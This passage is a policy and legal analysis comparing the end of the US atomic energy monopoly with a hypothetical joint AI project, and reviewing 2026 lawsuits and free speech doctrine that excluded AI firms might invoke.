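Thomas's proposal had meanwhile caught the interest of Dwight Eisenhower, who won the presidency in November 1952. A week after the election, a Commission official named Roy Snapp visited Eisenhower at a golf club in Georgia, carrying an envelope with top secret news of the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, 1952-1960* reports that Eisenhower began asking about Thomas's proposal before Snapp could open the envelope. Eisenhower said that private industry should do as much as it could in economic matters. Snapp told him that the Commission expected companies to take the lead in civilian nuclear power, but that the law would make it difficult for them to play a major role.

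In the spring of 1953, businessmen, engineers, scientists and educators founded the Atomic Industrial Forum to encourage private development. Executives of large corporations sat on its board. The Joint Committee spent two months in closed sessions with officials and industrial leaders, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and then held a month of public hearings. More than 50 people spoke for 46 companies, organisations and government agencies. Most said the industry would need government help with research, investment and safety.

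In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations on December 8, 1953, Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect fissionable material from the nuclear powers and distribute it for peaceful uses. To share nuclear technology abroad, he needed Congress to change US law. In February 1954 he asked it to allow more cooperation with friendly countries and to let private companies develop atomic power under government supervision.

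The Commission had drafted its own amendments, but the Joint Committee's chairman, Sterling Cole, thought they gave the president too much power. The committee wrote a new bill instead. Its counsel, George Norris, copied the licensing rules almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934, the law under which broadcasters get their licences.

Walker Cisler, by then president of Detroit Edison, told the committee that industry was eager to take part and that Congress had to decide whether companies could use their own funds to find economical ways to produce atomic power. Alfred Iddles, who ran the equipment manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox, warned that investors would need attractive enough terms. He thought some of the licensing rules and continued government ownership of nuclear fuel would put them off.

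The Commission and most of industry wanted to let companies own the fuel. The Joint Committee refused, because it thought Congress would never let private owners hold enough material to make weapons. The committee's first bill would have ended the special patent rules of 1946 without a transition. Eisenhower and Lewis Strauss, the Commission's new chairman, feared that a few companies would then dominate the industry with inventions they had made as government contractors. After a long dispute between the House and the Senate, the final law required patent holders to license such inventions to others for five years.

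Senators who favoured public power (electricity from government-owned suppliers) opposed the bill most fiercely. They objected to giving private companies a technology that taxpayers had funded, and wanted a strong government reactor programme. The proposed Dixon-Yates contract also made them more suspicious. Under it, the Commission would buy electricity from private utilities that planned a coal-fired plant on the Mississippi, in place of power from the government's Tennessee Valley Authority. Democrats suspected that the administration was using the Commission to undermine the Authority. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) says that the debate included one of the longest filibusters in Senate history. Eisenhower signed the bill on August 30, 1954.

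| | Under the 1946 Act | Under the 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Government ownership only | Private ownership under licence |
| Fissionable material | Government ownership only | Still government-owned, but licensed companies could use it |
| Information | Secret unless the Commission released it | More release for peaceful uses, though much stayed secret |
| Patents | None for making fissionable material or weapons | Allowed for civilian uses, with some compulsory licensing |
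| Weapons | Government monopoly | Government monopoly |

Public-power senators lost the main argument, but the patent rule shows that Congress took the danger of private monopoly seriously. If excluded AI firms tried to open a joint project, they could face similar opposition from people who wanted wider access to its research but did not want companies to profit from publicly funded work.

### Accident insurance and ownership of fuel

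Companies that had asked to enter the industry were slow to spend their own money on it. The first large power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was mostly a government project. Westinghouse designed the reactor, which the Commission owned and paid most of the cost of building. Duquesne Light supplied the site and the turbines, and agreed to buy the steam. The 1946 Act barred private ownership when the project began, and Mazuzan and Walker say the project also cost more than private industry was prepared to commit.

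Soon after the new law passed, the Commission invited companies to build and own demonstration reactors, and offered to lend them fuel and help pay for research. It received four proposals. Holl and colleagues report that two of the applicants wanted the government to run the project with industry taking part. By contrast, Consolidated Edison, a large New York electricity company, planned a reactor without federal financial help.

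Insurance was another obstacle. In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that damage from a major accident might exceed everything a company and its insurer owned. In October 1955 insurers thought they could provide about $25 million of liability cover for each plant. Representative Chet Holifield, a Democrat on the committee, complained that the industry had run a great propaganda campaign to be let in and was now "putting their big toe in the water". McCune acknowledged that it was awkward to ask for government insurance while companies were calling for less government control.

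Congress met the request with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators of large reactors had to buy the $60 million of private insurance then available, and the government promised up to $500 million more for each accident. The Act limited total liability to the sum, $560 million, so victims could not sue the company for damage beyond that.

The government owned the fuel until August 26, 1964, when Congress allowed companies to own it but kept the Commission's powers to regulate them. That was ten years after companies had won the right to own reactors and 18 years after the monopoly began. Orders for nuclear plants also boomed in the 1960s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the regulation of reactors, calls the boom "unanticipated" in its history of the period.

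### Did industry end the monopoly?

Companies certainly helped open the monopoly. Thomas's offer led to the study groups, whose reports gave Congress some evidence that private reactors were possible. Hewlett and Holl describe growing pressure from utilities and equipment makers in 1952.

But the Commission had wanted to involve companies since 1947, before Monsanto made its offer. Its staff drafted amendments to the law in May 1953, a month before the public hearings opened. It also decided how quickly companies gained access, letting them see more when their plans might produce plutonium and making them wait when weapons work needed its engineers and uranium. Mazuzan and Walker describe a movement inside the Commission and another in industry that together loosened the monopoly.

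In 1954, industry and the Commission both wanted private ownership of fuel, but the Joint Committee refused it on security grounds. This suggests that company pressure alone was not enough to end the monopoly.

Foreign competition explains the timing better than the country's need for electricity. In 1952 a presidential commission warned that fossil fuels might run seriously short as early as 1975, but the United States still had plenty of coal and oil, and its need for nuclear power seemed at least a generation away. Officials were more worried about losing prestige to Britain or the Soviet Union. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and feared that countries short of energy would move towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won it. Officials were already making an argument much like the one AI companies now make about China, so nuclear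 companies had little need to persuade them.

The companies were also reluctant to invest, which makes it hard to give them most of the credit for ending the monopoly. Eisenhower doubted that they would take part without large subsidies, and the National Security Council, which advised him on defence and foreign policy, expected the government to keep paying for long-term research. Company pressure probably brought the change forward and shaped some of its terms, but the monopoly ended when it did because the president, the Commission and the Joint Committee all wanted private companies involved.

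### The comparison with a joint AI project

A joint project that hired existing laboratories would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission, whose contractors did most of its work. Those contractors had an advantage once the market opened. Westinghouse, for example, worked on the Navy's submarine reactor at government expense, and the Shippingport design grew out of that work. If a joint project later allowed outside competitors, its contractors would have a similar lead. Compulsory patent licensing would help outsiders catch up less in AI than in atomic energy, because much of what they would need is in model weights, unpublished training methods and staff experience.

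Secrecy would at first hinder excluded AI firms less than it hindered companies interested in nuclear power. The government had controlled most nuclear knowledge from the start, so in 1951 companies needed security clearances just to find out whether nuclear power might be a business, and the study groups spent much of their time learning how reactors worked. Today private laboratories know how to do frontier training, so a joint project would need their help, and an excluded firm could judge for itself what it had lost. That advantage would shrink with time. The firm's researchers might leave for the project, and after eight years, the time between the two atomic energy laws, its methods would be badly out of date.

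When the 1946 Act was passed, no company was selling nuclear electricity, so nobody lost customers or income from it. An AI firm shut out of frontier training would have paying customers, shareholders and expensive data centres, and would probably resist at once instead of waiting for years. It would also offer to spend its own money, whereas the government had to coax electricity companies into spending theirs. That offer would mainly impress officials who wanted faster development.

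The comparison is weakest on which activities governments could safely open to private firms. Power reactors are distinct from bombs, so Congress could license reactors while keeping weapons and fuel under government ownership. With frontier AI, the model that earns the most money may also be the most dangerous. Forethought's exemption for models that cannot meaningfully automate AI research would make a similar distinction, but inspectors would find it much harder to check whether a model qualified than whether a company had built a reactor or a bomb. A joint project might therefore sell access to its models long before it let anyone else train a rival.

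Fissionable material was also easier to control than advanced chips are. The Commission owned all of it in the country and could withhold it. Private companies already own huge numbers of advanced chips and use them for many purposes besides frontier training, so governments could not simply withhold them.

Excluded AI firms would also have more people to persuade than the American nuclear companies did. Those companies needed Congress to change one law, and the agency running the monopoly supported them. The members of a joint AI project might all have to agree before private firms could resume frontier development, and a project that earned money from its monopoly would have a reason to object. The 1946 Act listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among the long-term aims of atomic development, which later reformers could cite. A firm that could not stop a joint project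 might lobby for its founding treaty to include a similar aim, and a date on which the ban on private frontier development would lapse unless the members voted to renew it.

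## Lawsuits against government orders that cut off an AI company

The nuclear companies waited eight years for Congress to change the law. An AI firm cut off by an executive order or an agency's decision could sue within days, as Anthropic and one of its customers did in 2026. Their cases are the best available evidence of how American courts might treat an excluded firm, although none of the challenged orders stopped anyone from training a model.

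### Grounds for a lawsuit

A company can argue that the government had no legal authority for its order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3. It held that a president's power must come from an Act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman's order. Justice Robert Jackson added a framework that courts still use. Under it, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president defies Congress.

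An executive order banning private frontier training without a statute behind it would be open to the same objection. But presidents usually claim that an existing statute authorizes their orders, so the dispute tends to be about what that statute means.

Three other claims concern how and why the government acted. Judge Rita Lin explained the tests for them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two rulings on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon:

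- **Arbitrary decision.** Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can cancel an agency's decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend, or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence.
- **No fair process.** The Fifth Amendment usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before it loses something the law protects. Courts weigh the company's interest and the risk of a mistake against the government's reasons for acting quickly.
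- **Retaliation.** The company must show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either of its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or giving any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, though not permanent residents.

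Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The department uses such letters to notify one company privately that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule for everyone. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends them to chip companies to control sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad.

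Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could give users access to powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already public.

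Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but negotiated instead of suing, and it publicly thanked the administration for working with it to resolve the matter.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The department withdrew the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, so it lasted 18 days.

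### Is access to a model an export?

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a "deemed export". A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, so the directive depended on the idea that a developer releases a model by letting someone use it.

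Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat access to Fable as an export. A user types a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to technology was not a release. According to Mayer Brown, the department had also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

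The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access to a model could distil it, as Anthropic had often warned. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and export rules still do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that the government could instead treat a model's individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items. Lutnick's letter, however, covered the models as a whole and named no such items.

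The letter was also much broader than one of the regulations it cited, which deals with military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some reason to worry about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreigner. The department had a broader basis in a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Even that law would be a poor basis for a ban on frontier training, because a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing.

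### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sells software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. The software relied on Fable 5, and some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the US government in Washington on June 23. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and told the judge that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact".

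MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of going beyond what three laws allow: the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency-powers law behind many US sanctions, and the Administrative Procedure Act. The last claim was harder to bring because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. Legion would probably have had to show that the directive was entirely outside the department's powers.

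The government withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, while the case was still pending. It is unclear what happened to the case afterwards.

### The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic

Anthropic's lawsuits began with the contract dispute over military uses of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and filed both cases on March 9.

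| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 supply chain law |
| Definition of the risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Interim relief | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
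| Appeals | The government appealed against the March order; both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled | Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on October 13; the case was continuing in November |

In California, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin thought Anthropic's restrictions alone could not explain the punishment, because the Pentagon had tolerated them for two years and had given the company a Top Secret clearance.

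The memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that argument. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to correct the mistake before the government acted. She accepted that nobody has a right to a government contract, but said that a company has a right to be considered for one.

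Lin read the statute's terms "adversary" and "sabotage" as referring to covert attacks, not to a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The government conceded that no law supported his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin also thought the official reasons were a pretext. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

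Anthropic lost on only one major point, its *Youngstown* claim against Trump's order. Lin held that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies what to stop using. An order to stop buying a product is much easier to defend on this ground than an order to seize a steel mill or one forbidding a company to train a model for its private customers.

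Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, still objected. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

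The D.C. Circuit largely sided with the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a tech trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains how the majority read the 2018 law. To "manipulate" a product could simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use could mean to refuse permission, so neither word required bad intent. The judges therefore asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and restrictions on what Claude would do were enough to fall under the law.

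Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3.

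Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She argued that the majority's reading would automatically make a contractor a supply chain risk if it was willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon found unreasonable.

### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. An American company that refuses a contract term is hard to call an "adversary", but it is plainly "any person". Both courts could therefore be right about whether Anthropic met the definition in the statute they were applying, although Henderson's objection to the majority's reading is serious.

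The two courts disagreed about retaliation and fair process even though the same Constitution applied in both, so the wording cannot explain that disagreement. Lin had to judge the government's whole response, including Trump's order and a boycott that the government could not defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about what the Pentagon could have in its systems, which made a security explanation more plausible.

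The courts also deferred to the government to different degrees. Lin accepted that judges owe deference on national security but still looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models, and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority held that balancing "the competing risks" was up to the president and the defence secretary. Supporters of a joint project would describe the dangers of private frontier training in similar terms, so judges might be reluctant to question the government's forecasts if an excluded firm sued. The firm could also lack the evidence of motive that Anthropic had, because a more careful government would not announce a punishment on social media before writing down its reasons.

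### What an Act of Congress would change

A clear law against frontier training outside the joint project would remove most of these claims. The president would have authority from Congress, the strongest position in Jackson's framework. Firms could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to call the ban itself arbitrary, because the act applies to agencies, not Congress. Congress also does not have to hear from each affected company before passing a general law. Retaliation claims would be hard to win too, because courts rarely strike down an otherwise valid law over the motives of the legislators who voted for it.

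The firm could still sue over how officials applied the law, for example if they refused it a licence without explanation or singled it out for criticising the government. It might also have claims over free speech and property, which an Act of Congress cannot remove. Congress would need to avoid naming companies, because the Constitution forbids laws that punish particular people without a trial.

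The Remote Access Security Act would have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If it passed, the government would no longer need to argue that using a model counts as exporting it, but a company could still claim retaliation. A successful lawsuit against an executive order may therefore mainly force the government to go to Congress. That would still help an excluded firm by giving it another chance to block the ban through lobbying.

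### Delay, interim relief and mootness

Anthropic waited 171 days for a final ruling in California and 200 days for one in the D.C. Circuit, even though the D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite the case. A firm barred from training for that long could fall well behind its competitors. It also could not recover its losses under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts cancel a decision but not award damages.

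Interim relief therefore matters a great deal. Lin blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued. Anthropic had told her that the actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries. The D.C. Circuit refused similar relief two weeks later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's access to AI during a war. A court could easily reason the same way about a joint project, weighing one firm's profits against a possible catastrophe.

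Anthropic's experience also shows how a government benefits from using several laws against a firm at once. The company's victory in California did not cancel the designation under the 2018 law, so the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude from its supply chain. A firm restricted under several statutes would have to win every case to lift all the restrictions.

The government can also avoid a ruling by withdrawing its order. A case becomes moot when a court can no longer give the plaintiff anything useful. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) dismissed as moot a case about noncitizens in the armed forces because the Defense Department had rescinded the disputed policy and not replaced it. The court also cancelled the lower court's judgment. Legion sued in the same circuit, so the government could have cited this decision against it.

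An exception applies when the government might repeat what it did. Lin relied on it in Anthropic's case, because the government was still defending its actions and would not agree to a binding order against them. Legion could have pointed out that the Commerce Department was free to send another letter. But once the models were back online, a customer had much less reason to pay lawyers to settle whether access is an export. Anthropic had even less reason, since it might need its next licence from the same department.

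## Free speech claims and right-to-compute laws

Even if Congress authorised a ban on frontier training, the ban would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An excluded firm could argue that the government was censoring it. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic does little to support this argument, because it protected the company's statements about the Pentagon, not its model.

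A developer might claim free speech protection for training a model, publishing its weights, the model's answers, and the facts that a state makes the developer disclose. Courts are likely to protect some of these much more than others.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

The result of a free speech case often depends on how closely the court examines the law. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Under that test, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually fails.

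Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that affect speech only incidentally and to many advertising rules. The government must show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option. If a law doesn't restrict speech at all, courts will accept almost any sensible reason for it.

The Supreme Court set out an intermediate test for laws restricting conduct that expresses a view in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court upheld his conviction because the government used the cards to run the draft and had banned destroying them for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions.

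### Training a model

Elon Musk's xAI has argued that training a model deserves strong free speech protection. In April 2026 it sued over Colorado's AI Act, which aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI called developing a model an "expressive act". It said Colorado was forcing it to change its training data and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to match the state's views on fairness and race.

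xAI relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. A developer likewise chooses what its model learns from and how it should answer. The firm could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records that showed what doctors prescribed, and argued that the data was merely a commodity. The Court disagreed and struck the law down, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech.

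The government could reply that training is mostly arithmetic on chips, and that nobody receives a message while it runs. Vermont's law singled out drug companies' marketing, whereas a limit on compute applies regardless of what a model will say. *Moody* is also a shaky basis for protecting AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a platform's claim might be weaker if it left its editorial decisions to an AI tool.

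A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral limit on training, or no First Amendment scrutiny if it found nothing expressive in training. A law dictating which views a model must learn could face strict scrutiny. As xAI describes it, Colorado's law is closer to the second kind, so a victory over it would do little to help a firm fighting a compute limit.

xAI made three other claims against Colorado, which Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists as interference with interstate commerce, vagueness and unequal treatment. The commerce claim would be useless against a joint project, because that doctrine restrains states, not Congress.

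On April 24 the federal government asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the court granted the request. xAI wanted the court to block enforcement before the law was due to take effect on June 30.

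The Justice Department based its own complaint on equal protection. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent their products from unintentionally affecting racial and other groups differently, while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department therefore did not need to endorse xAI's theory that developing a model is speech. That theory would make federal restrictions on AI companies harder to defend.

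### Publishing a model's weights

Open-weight developers can draw on lawsuits from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a controlled export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to publish encryption code without a licence.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules for exporting encryption software unlawfully restrained speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The ruling is therefore not binding precedent, though people often cite it as proof that code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said intermediate scrutiny was appropriate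 because code also makes computers do things.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that a developer can establish that code is speech and still lose. The hacker magazine *2600* had posted a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

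A large model's weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code to learn how a program works. Researchers do study weights, so a developer could use *Sorrell* to argue that they are scientific information. Courts would most likely follow *Junger* and *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny.

A rule that required developers to get official approval before publishing would be easier to attack than one that set a fixed limit. Courts call such approval requirements prior restraints and distrust them because an official can suppress something by delaying a decision. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the licensing rules partly because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to a judge.

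### A model's outputs

Chatbot users could claim a constitutional right to read a model's answers, even though the chatbot itself has no constitutional rights. They could cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign senders. The model's developer could add that it shaped the answers through training and instructions, as a publisher shapes a magazine.

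The argument against treating AI outputs as protected speech is that no person chose the particular words. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. Even if courts protect outputs generally, they will not protect material that is illegal whoever produces it, such as fraud. Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny to a law that banned answers about a particular subject.

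The most important 2026 ruling on AI outputs so far is a temporary block on Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The company argued that the law restricted speech based on its content and was too broad. The district court refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. An appeals court then issued the temporary block, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

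Minnesota's ban on nudification apps has critics who dislike both the apps and xAI. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argued that the state had not tailored the ban narrowly. That objection is less useful against a compute limit, which doesn't refer to any kind of picture or text. The district court's impatience with xAI is a more practical warning. An excluded firm that spent months lobbying after a ban became law could find it harder to get interim relief.

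### Disclosures that states require

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. The summary covers 12 topics, including the data's sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Small companies and open-weight developers must comply too.

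xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that California was making it speak about how it builds its model, Grok. It asked for strict scrutiny and said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answered that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems, and that xAI had not identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

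On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, even though they do not advertise anything. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the information helps the public decide whether to use one model or another. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

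The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force meanwhile. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ended. The question is fair because a state could claim that almost any fact about a model would help customers.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could nullify disclosure laws beyond the one covering training data. SB 53 would be an obvious target because it requires companies to publish safety frameworks. Although the Knight First Amendment Institute exists to defend free speech, its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* urges the court to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful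 information about commercial products.

A joint project would need companies to report large training runs, but they could do so confidentially to inspectors. That should be easier to defend than AB 2013, because the companies would not have to tell the public anything.

### Example: a ban above a compute threshold

Suppose Congress bans training runs above 10^27 operations outside the joint project but lets anyone train and publish smaller models. An excluded firm sues, arguing that the law stops it from creating its next model and the public from receiving that model's output.

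The government would first argue that the ban does not restrict speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that was being used for prostitution, without requiring the state to pass any free speech test. The closure stopped the shop from selling books, but the state was punishing the prostitution. A judge could similarly see a limit on computing as a limit on conduct, even if it also hinders speech.

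The firm has a better precedent in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 each year, so only a few large papers paid. The Court struck down the tax, partly because it singled out a small group of publishers. Chips are to a developer roughly what paper and ink are to a newspaper, and a high threshold would also affect only a few companies. But Minnesota's only reason for the tax was to raise money, while Congress could say it singled out the largest models because they are the most dangerous.

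A court that would otherwise apply intermediate scrutiny could apply strict scrutiny if Congress said it wanted to stop a model from spreading harmful ideas, because that goal concerns what the model says. Preventing a model from escaping human control or automating AI research concerns what it can do. Preventing it from giving instructions for making a biological weapon is harder to classify because it involves both.

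The firm would also object that the joint project could still build such models. A government-backed monopoly over the most capable source of text and advice looks more like control of information than a factory safety rule does. The objection would be much stronger if officials could also influence the project's models' output on politics.

Even so, the government would probably win. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about national security. Courts would defer to the government in the same way if excluded firms sued. Because those firms could still publish smaller models, the government could more easily show that it had left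 room for speech.

Under strict scrutiny the firm would have a much better chance. It could argue that a licence with safety inspections would be enough, and point to the exemption for outsiders in Forethought's draft treaty. Its case would also improve if the government lowered the threshold year after year, as the MAGIC paper proposes, until the ban reached university laboratories and ordinary start-ups.

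The government could not avoid these arguments by signing a treaty. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Some state legislators have proposed right-to-compute laws, which limit government restrictions on owning or using computing resources. The legislators want to protect computing without waiting for courts to decide whether it is speech.

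Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. Its sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier written a law protecting Bitcoin mining, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions on private computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is essentially strict scrutiny. The act applies to hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it would cover frontier training.

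The Act names four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- stopping nuisances caused by data centres

The law's list of interests that can justify restrictions does not include preventing a catastrophe, but the list is open-ended and a court would surely accept it. The state would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Operators of AI-controlled infrastructure must write a risk management policy, but legislators dropped an earlier requirement that operators be able to turn the AI off and return to human control.

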